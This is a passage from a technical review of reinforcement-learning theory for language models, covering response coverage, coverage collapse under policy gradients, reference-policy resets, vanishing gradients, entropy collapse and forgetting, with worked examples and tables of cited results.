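The profile at N is the share of the target's responses that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. Suppose the target is the model's own distribution restricted to Y*, the set of optimal responses. Every optimal response is then 1/π̂(Y* | x) times as likely under the target as under the model, and this ratio is also the average number of samples the model needs to produce an optimal response to prompt x. So the profile at N is the fraction of prompts that need N or more samples on average, and response coverage is the mean over prompts of the average number of samples needed. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the profile determines how far best-of-N falls short of the target.

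The KL divergence from the target to the model is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. A few responses that hardly matter can make this average large or even infinite. Suppose one document in a thousand has some property and the model is trained on 500 documents. There is a 61% chance that none of them has the property. In that case, the model that fits the data best gives the property a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.001 for every N above 1, because the model gives too little probability only to the one document in a thousand that has the property.

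A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful for long responses. Chen and colleagues show that Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e). If a model differs from its training distribution by 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of 20 nats, and N would have to be about 10^87 to bring the bound to 10%. They avoid this problem in their main theorem by analysing coverage directly. For the model that best fits the data, the resulting coverage bound has no spurious dependence on response length, and it improves faster with more data when N is large.

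Chen and colleagues also trained small models on a graph-reasoning task. The final KL divergence grew linearly with problem length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. During training, the divergence kept falling, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the success rate of best-of-N followed coverage more closely than it followed KL divergence. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy may therefore get a worse starting model for reinforcement learning.

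The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. It compares the model with its training data, so it is useful for a task only if the data contain good answers to that task. If the data distribution gives a correct answer 10% of the time and the profile at N/10 is 1%, best-of-N falls short by about 10%.

### What the older convergence proofs guarantee

Alekh Agarwal, Sham Kakade and colleagues, in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2021), and Mei and colleagues in 2020 helped to establish that softmax policy gradients reach the best possible reward, even though the expected reward is not a concave function of the logits. Huang and colleagues give the general form of the inequality behind such proofs:

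J* − J(π_t) ≤ c · max(π*/π_t) · ‖∇J(π_t)‖

Here J is the expected reward, J* is its highest possible value, π_t is the policy after t steps, π* is an optimal policy and c is a constant. The middle factor is the largest value, over all responses, of the response's probability under π* divided by its probability under π_t. If there is only one optimal response, this factor is one divided by that response's probability under π_t.

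We can check the inequality by hand when there are only two responses, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Let p be the probability of the correct response. The shortfall in reward is 1 − p, and the gradient has length √2 · p(1 − p), so the shortfall equals the gradient's length divided by (√2 · p). When p is one in a million, the gradient is tiny even though the shortfall is close to its maximum of 1.

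A guarantee on the speed of learning depends on the smallest value p reaches during training. Older proofs that allow a non-uniform starting policy often leave this minimum in the final bound. Mei and colleagues also proved a lower bound showing that the policy can stay near a worse response for a number of steps inversely proportional to the optimal response's initial probability. That delay is mild if the initial probability is 1/6, so a good base model would avoid a long delay if the probability never fell.

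On a single prompt with a pass-or-fail reward, the expected reward is the probability of an optimal response, so an exact gradient step that raises one also raises the other. This is not guaranteed if responses can earn partial reward, or if many prompts share the same weights, because average success can then rise while success on a hard prompt falls.

### How the best response can become rare while reward rises

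Huang and colleagues give an example with partial reward, one prompt and a softmax policy that has a separate logit for every response, so no response affects another through shared weights. The best response has reward 1 and a base probability of 1/6. A near-best response has reward 1 − 3ε and a base probability of 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over at least 1/ε responses with reward 0.

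At the start, the average reward is about 1/2, so both good responses are about 1/2 above average. The near-best response is twice as common, so its logit rises twice as fast. The reward difference of 3ε is too small to make up for this. The near-best response's lead grows, and its rising share eventually lowers the probability of the best response as well as the worthless ones.

The proof about equally rewarded actions gives the numbers when ε is very small. The reciprocals exp(−θ) start at 6 for the best response and 3 for the near-best one, and their difference stays at about 3. Each worthless logit hardly moves, because there are so many of them to share the change. Under the continuous gradient without a penalty, the policy then goes through these stages:

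| Average reward | Best response | Near-best response | All worthless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| 0.95 | 3.0% | 92.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.995 | 0.33% | 99.2% | 0.50% |

The reward rises steadily while the expected number of samples needed to draw the best response grows from 6 to about 300. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. The best response starts to gain on the near-best one only when the worthless responses together are about 6ε times as common as the best response. Reaching that point takes a very long time because the best and worthless responses become rarer together, with the best response levelling off at about two-thirds of the worthless total.

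The theorem holds for every ε up to 1/64, every learning rate α up to 1/5 and every strength of KL penalty, including none. Before the policy can stay within ε of the best reward, its coverage must pass through a value between e^(1/(4√ε))/7 and 3e^(1/(4√ε)). Getting there takes at least e^(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε) gradient steps. At ε = 0.0001 and the highest learning rate, the probability of the best response falls below one in ten billion during training, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Larger batches would not help, because the gradients are already exact. Best-of-N with 20 samples from the starting model would find the same response 97.4% of the time.

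These figures depend heavily on ε. The lower bound is about 680 steps at ε = 0.001, but only about one step at ε = 0.01, which is no restriction. The policy that gets stuck is only 3ε below the best reward, so at ε = 0.0001 it earns 0.9997. A developer would rarely care about the missing reward, though it could matter if the near-best response was a shortcut that failed outside training.

Huang and colleagues ran a simulation with a larger gap to make the effect visible. The best response had a base probability of 1/16, the second-best had a reward of 0.8, and there were 100 worthless alternatives. Policy gradient with a weak penalty for moving away from the base model plateaued for a long time and took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. The simulation used 102 probabilities rather than a language model. They expect the collapse to persist in practice because their example is so simple,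 but they do not measure it in a trained model.

### Why a penalty towards the base model does not prevent it

In the example, the base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6. A penalty for leaving the base model that is strong enough to protect this probability also prevents the policy from getting within ε of the best reward. To get that close, the policy must give the near-best response at most 1/3 of its probability, so the best response must be at least twice as common. Under the tilted distribution, the ratio of best to near-best is ½ · exp(3ε/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. This ratio reaches 2 only if β is at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 2.2ε.

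A penalty this weak does little to counter the collapse. At ε = 0.0001 the coefficient is at most 0.00022. When the best response has become a thousand times rarer than in the base model, the penalty adds only about 0.0015 to its effective reward, and the gradient scales that amount by the response's current probability, which is tiny. The policy eventually approaches the tilted distribution, but only after the collapse is complete.

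A strong penalty instead limits how much training can improve the policy. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives only about 73% of its probability to the two good responses.

### Moving the reference

Huang and colleagues keep the strong penalty but update the reference policy. Their algorithm, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, trains for a while under the penalty, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. In each round, the target is the current reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to π0 · exp(t · r/β). This is the tilted distribution with an effective penalty of β/t, which weakens each round.

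The best response never becomes less likely along this path. In the example with β = 1, its probability rises from 17% to 24% after one round and 29% after two. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then 0.88.

A short argument bounds the number of rounds. Write s for t/β, and let Z(s) be the sum of π0(y) · exp(s · r(y)) over all responses. The slope of log Z(s) is the average reward J(s) of the tilted policy, which never falls as s grows. Since log Z(0) = 0, this gives log Z(s) ≤ s · J(s). On the other side, the optimal responses alone contribute P* · exp(s · r*) to the sum, where r* is the highest reward and P* is the base model's probability of earning it. Putting the two together gives

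r* − J(s) ≤ log(1/P*) / s

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/P*. A base model that succeeds once in a million tries needs at most about eight times as many exact rounds as one that succeeds once in six.

In practice, each round only approximates its target, and the errors could build up. The central theorem on resets allows an error of up to 1/(64 · C · T² · log(eT)) nats in each of T rounds, where C is the base model's coverage. The final policy is then within β · log(2C)/T of the best reward. On most prompts, every policy along the way produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. For C = 6 and β = 1, 249 rounds are enough to get within ε = 0.01 of the best reward, if the error in each round is below about 6 billionths of a nat. The guarantee on how often policies produce optimal responses then holds for at least 80% of prompts.

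Such accuracy is far from current practice, in which developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch of samples. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should optimise more in each round, but in their own simulation the policy learned faster with less thorough rounds. It reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps with a fixed reference, 2,911 steps when the reference was reset every 100 steps, and 520 steps when it was reset every 10.

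Several developers already moved the reference before this theory existed. DeepSeek-R1's training and ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, both reset it periodically. ProRL added the resets because the penalty had started to dominate the loss and slow learning. The Kimi models' algorithms have no explicit penalty, but they fit the log-ratio between the new and current policies to the reward, which has the same effect.

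In the theory, PPO's clipping rule instead limits how much a few responses with large probability ratios can distort an estimate from a finite batch. Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping without a penalty can prevent collapse.

### What the guarantees assume about the network

To count gradient steps and samples, we need to say how weights produce probabilities. Huang and colleagues use softmax linear policies:

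π_θ(y | x) = exp(φ(x, y) · θ) / Σ exp(φ(x, y′) · θ)

Each pair of prompt x and response y has d fixed numbers, φ(x, y), called features, and training adjusts only the weight vector θ. This represents a pretrained network in which training changes only a final layer. The reward must also be linear in these features, so r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ* for some vector θ*.

The analysis depends on the assumption about the reward, which makes multiplying the current policy by exp(r/β) the same as adding θ*/β to its weights. The model can therefore represent the target of every round. A strong penalty also keeps the ratio between successive policies below a constant, which prevents the gradient from vanishing within a round.

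Let B be the largest feature length multiplied by the length of θ*. A version of PPO with resets, no clipping and β = B needs on the order of C · B³/ε³ gradient steps, ignoring logarithms, and about d times as many samples. A method that compares pairs of responses reduces the dependence on d to a logarithm. Huang and colleagues also give what they believe is the first such guarantee for a Kimi-style algorithm, with slightly worse exponents.

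All these bounds are polynomial, while the lower bound for a fixed reference is exponential. But the bounds clearly favour resets only when ε is very small. At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is a trillion, more than the 57 billion steps in the lower bound for the fixed reference. Neither formula predicts the length of an actual run.

Frozen features also leave out part of what training on reward might do. If a right and a wrong answer have identical features, no choice of θ can change their relative probability. The linear-reward assumption excludes this case, because it would give both answers the same reward. The theory therefore assumes that the base model already represents the difference between good and bad answers, and that training only has to weight it correctly. A real network can change its features during training, which might add distinctions the base model lacked or remove ones it had. The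 bounds on probability ratios might then fail too.

The features are defined on complete responses, so the theory does not describe how the model builds an answer token by token. Over a thousand tokens, small changes in each token's probability can multiply into a very large ratio between the response's new and old probabilities. Huang and colleagues list the lack of a token-by-token account as a limitation of their work, along with the lack of coverage of tasks in which the model interacts with an environment over many rounds.

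### When all the samples earn the same reward

Coverage collapse is one way for the gradient to disappear. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified a more general condition that can already hold at the start of training. A policy gradient compares rewards with their average, so it has nothing to compare if every response earns about the same. For a prompt x, let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses. They prove that

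‖∇J(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the response length and γ measures how strongly the weights can affect the logits. The bound does not involve the average reward. A model that always earns 0.2 on a prompt is as stuck as one that always earns 0.9.

With a pass-or-fail reward, σ² is p(1 − p), so rare success is one cause of a small σ². In a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that training on reward takes time at least on the order of 1/σ², while supervised fine-tuning takes only on the order of log(1/σ). This agrees with the 1/p0 scaling for training on expected reward and the log(1/p0) scaling for training on log-likelihood.

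They looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the reward was low and almost constant. One of these three asked for a sentence describing a table, and before fine-tuning, the model often just continued the text. On that dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial σ and how much its reward later changed was 0.46 under reinforcement learning and 0.16 under supervised fine-tuning. On film reviews, where few prompts had the problem, the correlation was 0.72 under both methods.

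Such prompts might improve slowly only because the model never samples a good answer. To rule out this explanation, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They trained each network to spread its probability over several labels for every example. Then they rewarded one label, which for some examples was not among those the network had learned. Reinforcement learning did not reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly.

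Raising the learning rate, flattening the output distribution and rewarding entropy did not help on the text datasets. The Adam optimiser did not help either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and the stuck prompts still contribute almost nothing to that gradient. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning did help. On one question-answering dataset, fine-tuning on 1% of the examples for 40% of the usual steps let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the number of stuck prompts, but it also taught the models the format of the task, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from restoring the gradient.

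### Experiments that change the prior and the reward

Clay and colleagues tested both conditions on language models by changing the base model's chance of success and the amount of partial credit. In addition to the film quotation, they used a competition problem that asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. The graded reward for the quotation depended on how many single-character edits separated the response from the target. For the competition problem, a second language model checked five intermediate steps and gave more credit for the later ones.

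The success rates before and after training were:

| Model and task | Before training | After pass-or-fail reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, quotation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, problem | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
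| Same model with the answer suppressed, problem | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the pass-or-fail reward, the four models that had first learned the quotation through supervised fine-tuning rose from between 8% and 43% to between 92% and 100%. The suppressed versions started at zero and never learned it. Their failure is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning a model to avoid a phrase may do other damage besides lowering the phrase's probability. But the unmodified Qwen3-8B also started at zero and learned nothing.

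The experiment by Clay and colleagues does not establish a starting success rate below which learning is impossible. They write that Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 0.48%, failed entirely with the pass-or-fail reward, but in their evaluation its success rate rose twentyfold, to 10%. The two-action formula predicts that a start at 0.48% takes about six times as long as one at 3.52% under the plain gradient, or about three times as long if the update divides by the standard deviation. Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, stayed on its plateau for 40 steps, so a similar model starting at 0.48% might need between 110 and 260 steps to leave it.

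Coverage also does not explain all the differences in the table. Qwen2-7B on the quotation and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the competition problem both needed fewer than 30 samples per success at the start. Training with the pass-or-fail reward raised the first model's success rate to 99.9% but left the second's at about 10%. The models and tasks differ in many ways, and the second figure comes from only 128 samples, or about 13 correct answers. The gap may exist because every correct quotation is the same string, so each success reinforces a response that will be correct again, whereas correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ.

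The graded rewards are a clearer example of something response coverage misses. The optimal response is equally rare at the start with or without partial credit, so coverage is the same. But partial credit makes rewards vary among failed attempts, which restores the gradient that Razin and colleagues found missing. The model can then improve in stages, because at each stage it samples responses from the next stage often enough to learn from them. On the competition problem, partial credit raised the final success rate from 10% to 92%. The researchers had to know the solution to choose the five steps, so the reward gave the model information that a checker of final answers does not have.

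Clay and colleagues claim that graded rewards can teach behaviour of negligible probability, based on starting rates between about 0.3% and 4%. Graded rewards never produced an exact match when the measured starting rate was zero. The model with the suppressed answer still learned something under the graded reward, since its average reward rose to about 0.6. A response earns that much credit for completing all five steps without giving the right answer, which is 117, and also for answering 118, a near miss that counts one solution twice.

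Partial credit can also lead to coverage collapse. The target quotation has 68 characters, so a copy with one wrong letter gets a reward of about 0.985 and a perfect copy gets 1. If the base model produces the flawed copy more often, the plain gradient can reinforce it first and make the perfect copy rarer. Clay and colleagues did not measure this, but they found that models already trained on the quotation produced fewer exact matches with the graded reward than with the pass-or-fail one. They suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the last details right.

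## Why does the range of outputs narrow?

A model that learns to answer correctly has to stop giving wrong answers, so some narrowing is unavoidable. Training can also reduce the variety among correct answers, even though this does not increase the reward. Researchers usually report only the entropy, which falls in both cases.

### The narrowing that reward requires

Suppose a base model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.30, a different correct answer B with probability 0.10, and one wrong answer with probability 0.60. The reward is 1 for A or B and 0 for the wrong answer. Conditioning the base model on success removes the wrong answer and rescales the rest, so A has probability 0.75 and B has 0.25. The tilted distribution approaches this conditioned distribution as the KL penalty shrinks. The conditioned distribution's KL divergence from the base model is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats,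 and its entropy is 0.56 nats, down from 0.90 for the base model.

A policy can earn a perfect score with less narrowing than that. A policy split evenly between A and B earns the same reward with an entropy of 0.69 nats, though its KL divergence is slightly higher, at 1.06 nats.

The plain policy gradient instead goes on to favour A, because it samples A more often than B. The rule that the difference between the two reciprocals exp(−θ) stays constant gives the stages of training:

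| Policy | A | B | Wrong | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.90 |
| Plain gradient at 90% success | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Plain gradient at 99% success | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.22 |
| Plain gradient at 99.9% success | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| Base model conditioned on success | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.56 |

In the limit, A has all the probability, the entropy is zero, and the KL divergence is 1.20 nats. The difference between an entropy of 0.56 nats and zero comes from the path of training, not the reward.

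If the failures are more varied, most of the fall in entropy comes from removing mistakes. With sixty different wrong answers at 1% each, the base model's entropy is 3.35 nats, and conditioning on success still leaves 0.56. A large drop in entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost good alternatives.

Real training runs seem to keep narrowing after accuracy stops improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, single-sample accuracy barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell from 75.2% to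 70.6%. The three-answer example does not fully explain that fall, because losing B in that example does no harm as long as A is right. The explanation also requires that the model use the same weights for every problem, so that practice on one problem can make a method rarer on another where only that method works.

### When an update lowers entropy

A short derivation gives the condition for entropy to fall. Write the entropy as H = −Σ π_i · log π_i, and change each logit by a small amount dθ_i. In a softmax policy, each probability changes by

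dπ_i = π_i · (dθ_i − m), where m = Σ π_j · dθ_j

The change in entropy is −Σ dπ_i · log π_i − Σ dπ_i. The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Substituting for dπ_i in the first sum gives

dH = −Σ π_i · log π_i · (dθ_i − m) = −Cov(log π, dθ)

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the current policy. Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong mostly to responses that were already likely. Rewarding a likely response or penalising a rare one tends to lower it, and rewarding a rare response or penalising a likely one tends to raise it.

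Under the plain gradient, dθ_i is proportional to π_i · (r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward. At the start of the three-answer example, the most likely answer is wrong, so the covariance is negative and entropy rises. Entropy peaks at about 0.98 nats, when roughly 60% of attempts succeed, and then falls towards zero. In the version with sixty rare mistakes, the rewards and the success rate are the same, but the covariance is positive and entropy falls from the first step. Reward can therefore raise or lower entropy. It lowers entropy when the model's most likely answers tend to be right, which is common in a well-trained base model.

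In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapt a derivation by Liu to give this result for the choice of each token. The formula assumes a separate logit for every token in every context and holds only for small steps. To test it on a real network, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared the covariance with the drop in entropy at each step. The two curves had similar shapes, high early in training and then levelling off. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones. The test supports the direction of the effect more than its exact size, because they treated each whole response as one action and divided its log-probability by its length, which the derivation does not do.

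### A fitted law for entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also trained 11 base models on mathematics and coding, without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and then fell slowly towards zero, while accuracy rose and levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

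Within each run, one curve fitted the relation between accuracy R and average entropy per token H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely choices the model has at each token, so accuracy falls linearly as that number grows. At zero entropy the model has one choice and accuracy is b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as the ceiling for that model and dataset.

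A smooth curve with two free constants will fit many pairs of quantities that rise and fall together, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the law. Cui and colleagues provided stronger evidence by fitting the constants to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and predicting the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms gave the same curve, and the constants changed smoothly with model size. The law is still empirical, because the covariance formula contains no term for accuracy on test problems. Cui and colleagues warn that the law may not be universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training data from another policy.

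They interpret the law to mean that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy. But training with their own remedies doesn't follow the law's curve. One of them, KL-Cov, applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as ordinary GRPO did. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. If accuracy depended on entropy as the law describes, higher entropy should have lowered accuracy.

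### Accuracy without a loss of entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the trade directly by holding entropy near its starting level. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, at about 0.37 nats per token, and added an entropy bonus to the objective whenever the model fell below it. The bonus grew while entropy was too low and shrank once it recovered. They also varied other parts of the recipe, with these results:

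| Training run | Entropy per token | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.37 | 20.4% | 13.2% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 19.0% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 21.1% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 18.0% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 18.6% |
| Only updates with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
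| Only updates with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7% | 18.7% |

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline, so it is positive when a response did better than average. Entropy in the trained models varies by a factor of 60, but their accuracy in mathematics stays between 42% and 46%. A curve of the form −a · exp(H) + b, where H is entropy, fitted to the base model and the run with four updates, predicts about 25% accuracy at an entropy of 0.309. The model with that entropy reached 45.4%. A fit to two points is crude, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

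So the gain in accuracy does not require the fall in entropy, at least for this model. Lower entropy may still help on some tasks. During training, accuracy on coding problems, which the training data did not include, tended to rise as entropy fell (rank correlation −0.89). Accuracy on following instructions tended to fall with entropy (0.63), and on the mathematics benchmarks the correlation was mostly weak. Jin and colleagues also found that low entropy came with overconfidence. Training raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right.

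### Which updates cause the loss

The last two rows of the table show the effects of reward and punishment separately. When Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with positive or zero advantage, entropy collapsed further than in any other run. When they trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantage, entropy more than doubled from its starting value, and the model still learned. They attribute the difference to likely tokens being sampled more often, so that positive updates mostly strengthen those tokens and negative updates mostly weaken them.

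That explanation is incomplete. With a pass-or-fail reward and exact gradients on a single prompt, positive and negative updates push the policy in the same direction. Let p be the probability of success. Correct responses have an advantage of 1 − p and contribute (1 − p) · ∇p to the gradient. Wrong responses have an advantage of −p and a total probability of 1 − p, so they contribute −p · ∇(1 − p), which equals p · ∇p. Both contributions are positive multiples of ∇p. Likely tokens get more positive updates, but each positive update to a different token lowers their logits.

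The measured difference must therefore come from something this calculation leaves out. One candidate is the weight given to different prompts, since positive updates count for more on hard prompts and negative ones on easy prompts. Another is the reuse of samples, since several updates on one batch keep raising the probability of the same sampled tokens without fresh samples to balance them. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, going from one update per batch to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018.

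Clipping also affects the range of outputs, because it treats rare and common tokens differently. Under the usual setting, an update stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20% from its value when the batch was sampled. A token at 1% can reach only 1.2% before the push stops, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The upper limit therefore holds back rare good tokens and lowers entropy. When Jin and colleagues raised it from 20% to 28%, entropy grew during training instead of collapsing. The lower limit raises entropy, because it stops updates from pushing rare tokens down further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses clipping with random rewards, where no response is better than another on average, and reports both effects. Part of the narrowing in ordinary runs may therefore be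 unrelated to which answers are right.

### When entropy grows out of control

Methods meant to prevent entropy collapse can instead make entropy rise too far. Jin and colleagues note that a fixed entropy bonus does little if it is too small and makes entropy rise rapidly if it is too large. Raising the upper clipping limit doesn't set a target entropy either, so entropy can drift. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports this problem in a small search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. In the fifth version, which limited updates on high-covariance tokens, entropy oscillated by smaller and smaller amounts.

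An entropy bonus can make a model's outputs increasingly random because even a few bad tokens can ruin a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 63% of 1,000-token answers contain at least one nonsense token. Once nearly every answer fails, all the rewards in a group are equal and the policy gradient disappears, but the entropy bonus keeps pushing the model towards random text.

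Average entropy per token also does not distinguish useful variety from noise. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two methods at the start of a 1,000-token solution. The choice adds 0.69 nats to the entropy of the whole response but only 0.0007 nats to the average per token. Taking 1% of the probability at every token and spreading it over the entire vocabulary adds about 0.16 nats per token, over 200 times as much, and ruins almost every solution. A training recipe can therefore keep entropy high without preserving different ways of solving problems.

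### The older case of human preferences

Researchers noticed narrowing in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) before RLVR became common. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models and adds that they may lose the pretrained model's calibration. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF models produced less diverse outputs than models with only supervised fine-tuning.

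When the reward is learned from human preferences, the objective itself can reduce variety, even if the optimiser reaches it exactly. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(r2 − r1)), where r1 and r2 are the answers' rewards. If 70% of people prefer answer 1, its reward is higher by ln(7/3), or 0.85. Suppose the base model gives both answers equally often. With a penalty coefficient β of 1, the optimal policy gives answer 1 70% of the time, matching the preferences. At β = 0.1, the odds of answer 1 are nearly 5,000 to one, and the answer that 30% of people prefer almost disappears. The base model also biases the result. If it gives answer 1 only 20% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives that answer 37% of the time, although most people prefer it.

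*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. It attributes the bias to the KL penalty and proposes replacing the penalty with a preference-matching regulariser. In the two-answer example, an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 achieves this matching. It makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r), which gives 70% and 30% regardless of the base model. Matching preferences makes sense for questions of taste, but less so when 30% of people prefer a factual error.

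Later work criticizes the objective more generally. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, titled *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The tilt formula supports that claim when rewards differ and the penalty is weak, since the output with the highest reward then gets almost all the probability. Learned rewards meet the first condition because they are almost never exactly tied. A checker, however, gives every correct answer the same reward, so the tilt keeps the base model's proportions among them. The objective can therefore cause the loss of variety under human preferences, but in RLVR the loss has to come from the path of training or from errors in following the gradient.

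### RL's Razor

Although reinforcement learning narrows the policy, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that it damages a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, either with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, or with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier performance on these benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

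To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough to train a network to completion. They taught the network to recognise clothing and to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even). They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence between the base and trained models, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the same KL measure explained 71%.

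Two further experiments suggest that the distribution matters more than the algorithm. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the base network, and supervised training on those labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning. In the second, supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's results. They also compared four methods on the science questions to test whether learning from wrong answers reduced forgetting, and found that training on the model's own samples protected it instead. A version of REINFORCE that used only the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from good and bad answers written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

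From these results they propose the principle in their title: among all policies that solve a task, on-policy reinforcement learning prefers the one closest in KL divergence to the base model. The theoretical argument starts from an exact identity. If a policy q always succeeds, and the base model π0 succeeds with probability p0, then

KL(q ‖ π0) = KL(q ‖ π0 conditioned on success) + log(1/p0)

The first term is zero only when q equals the conditioned base model, so the conditioned base model is the nearest perfect policy. In the three-answer example, it is the 75:25 split. Shenfeld and colleagues then describe the policy gradient as a loop that conditions the current policy on success, fits the model to the result, and repeats. They prove that this loop converges to the nearest perfect policy the model can represent if the set of possible policies is an exponential family and the fitting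 errors add up to a finite total. They acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not in general form an exponential family.

The plain gradient fails the condition on errors even in the three-answer example, where the shape is right. After one small gradient step, the policy differs from its conditioned version by an error about equal to the remaining failure rate. Late in training, that rate shrinks like 1/(2t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate, so the sum of the errors grows without limit. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the policy ends up producing only A instead of reaching the 75:25 split. Under the natural gradient, the failure rate shrinks exponentially, so the total error is finite and the policy reaches the nearest solution.

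The theorem concerns KL(π ‖ π0), which averages over the trained model's responses, but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π0 ‖ π), which averages over the base model's responses. KL(π0 ‖ π) becomes infinite if the trained model completely stops making a mistake the base model sometimes made. In the digit task, KL(π ‖ π0) predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variance.

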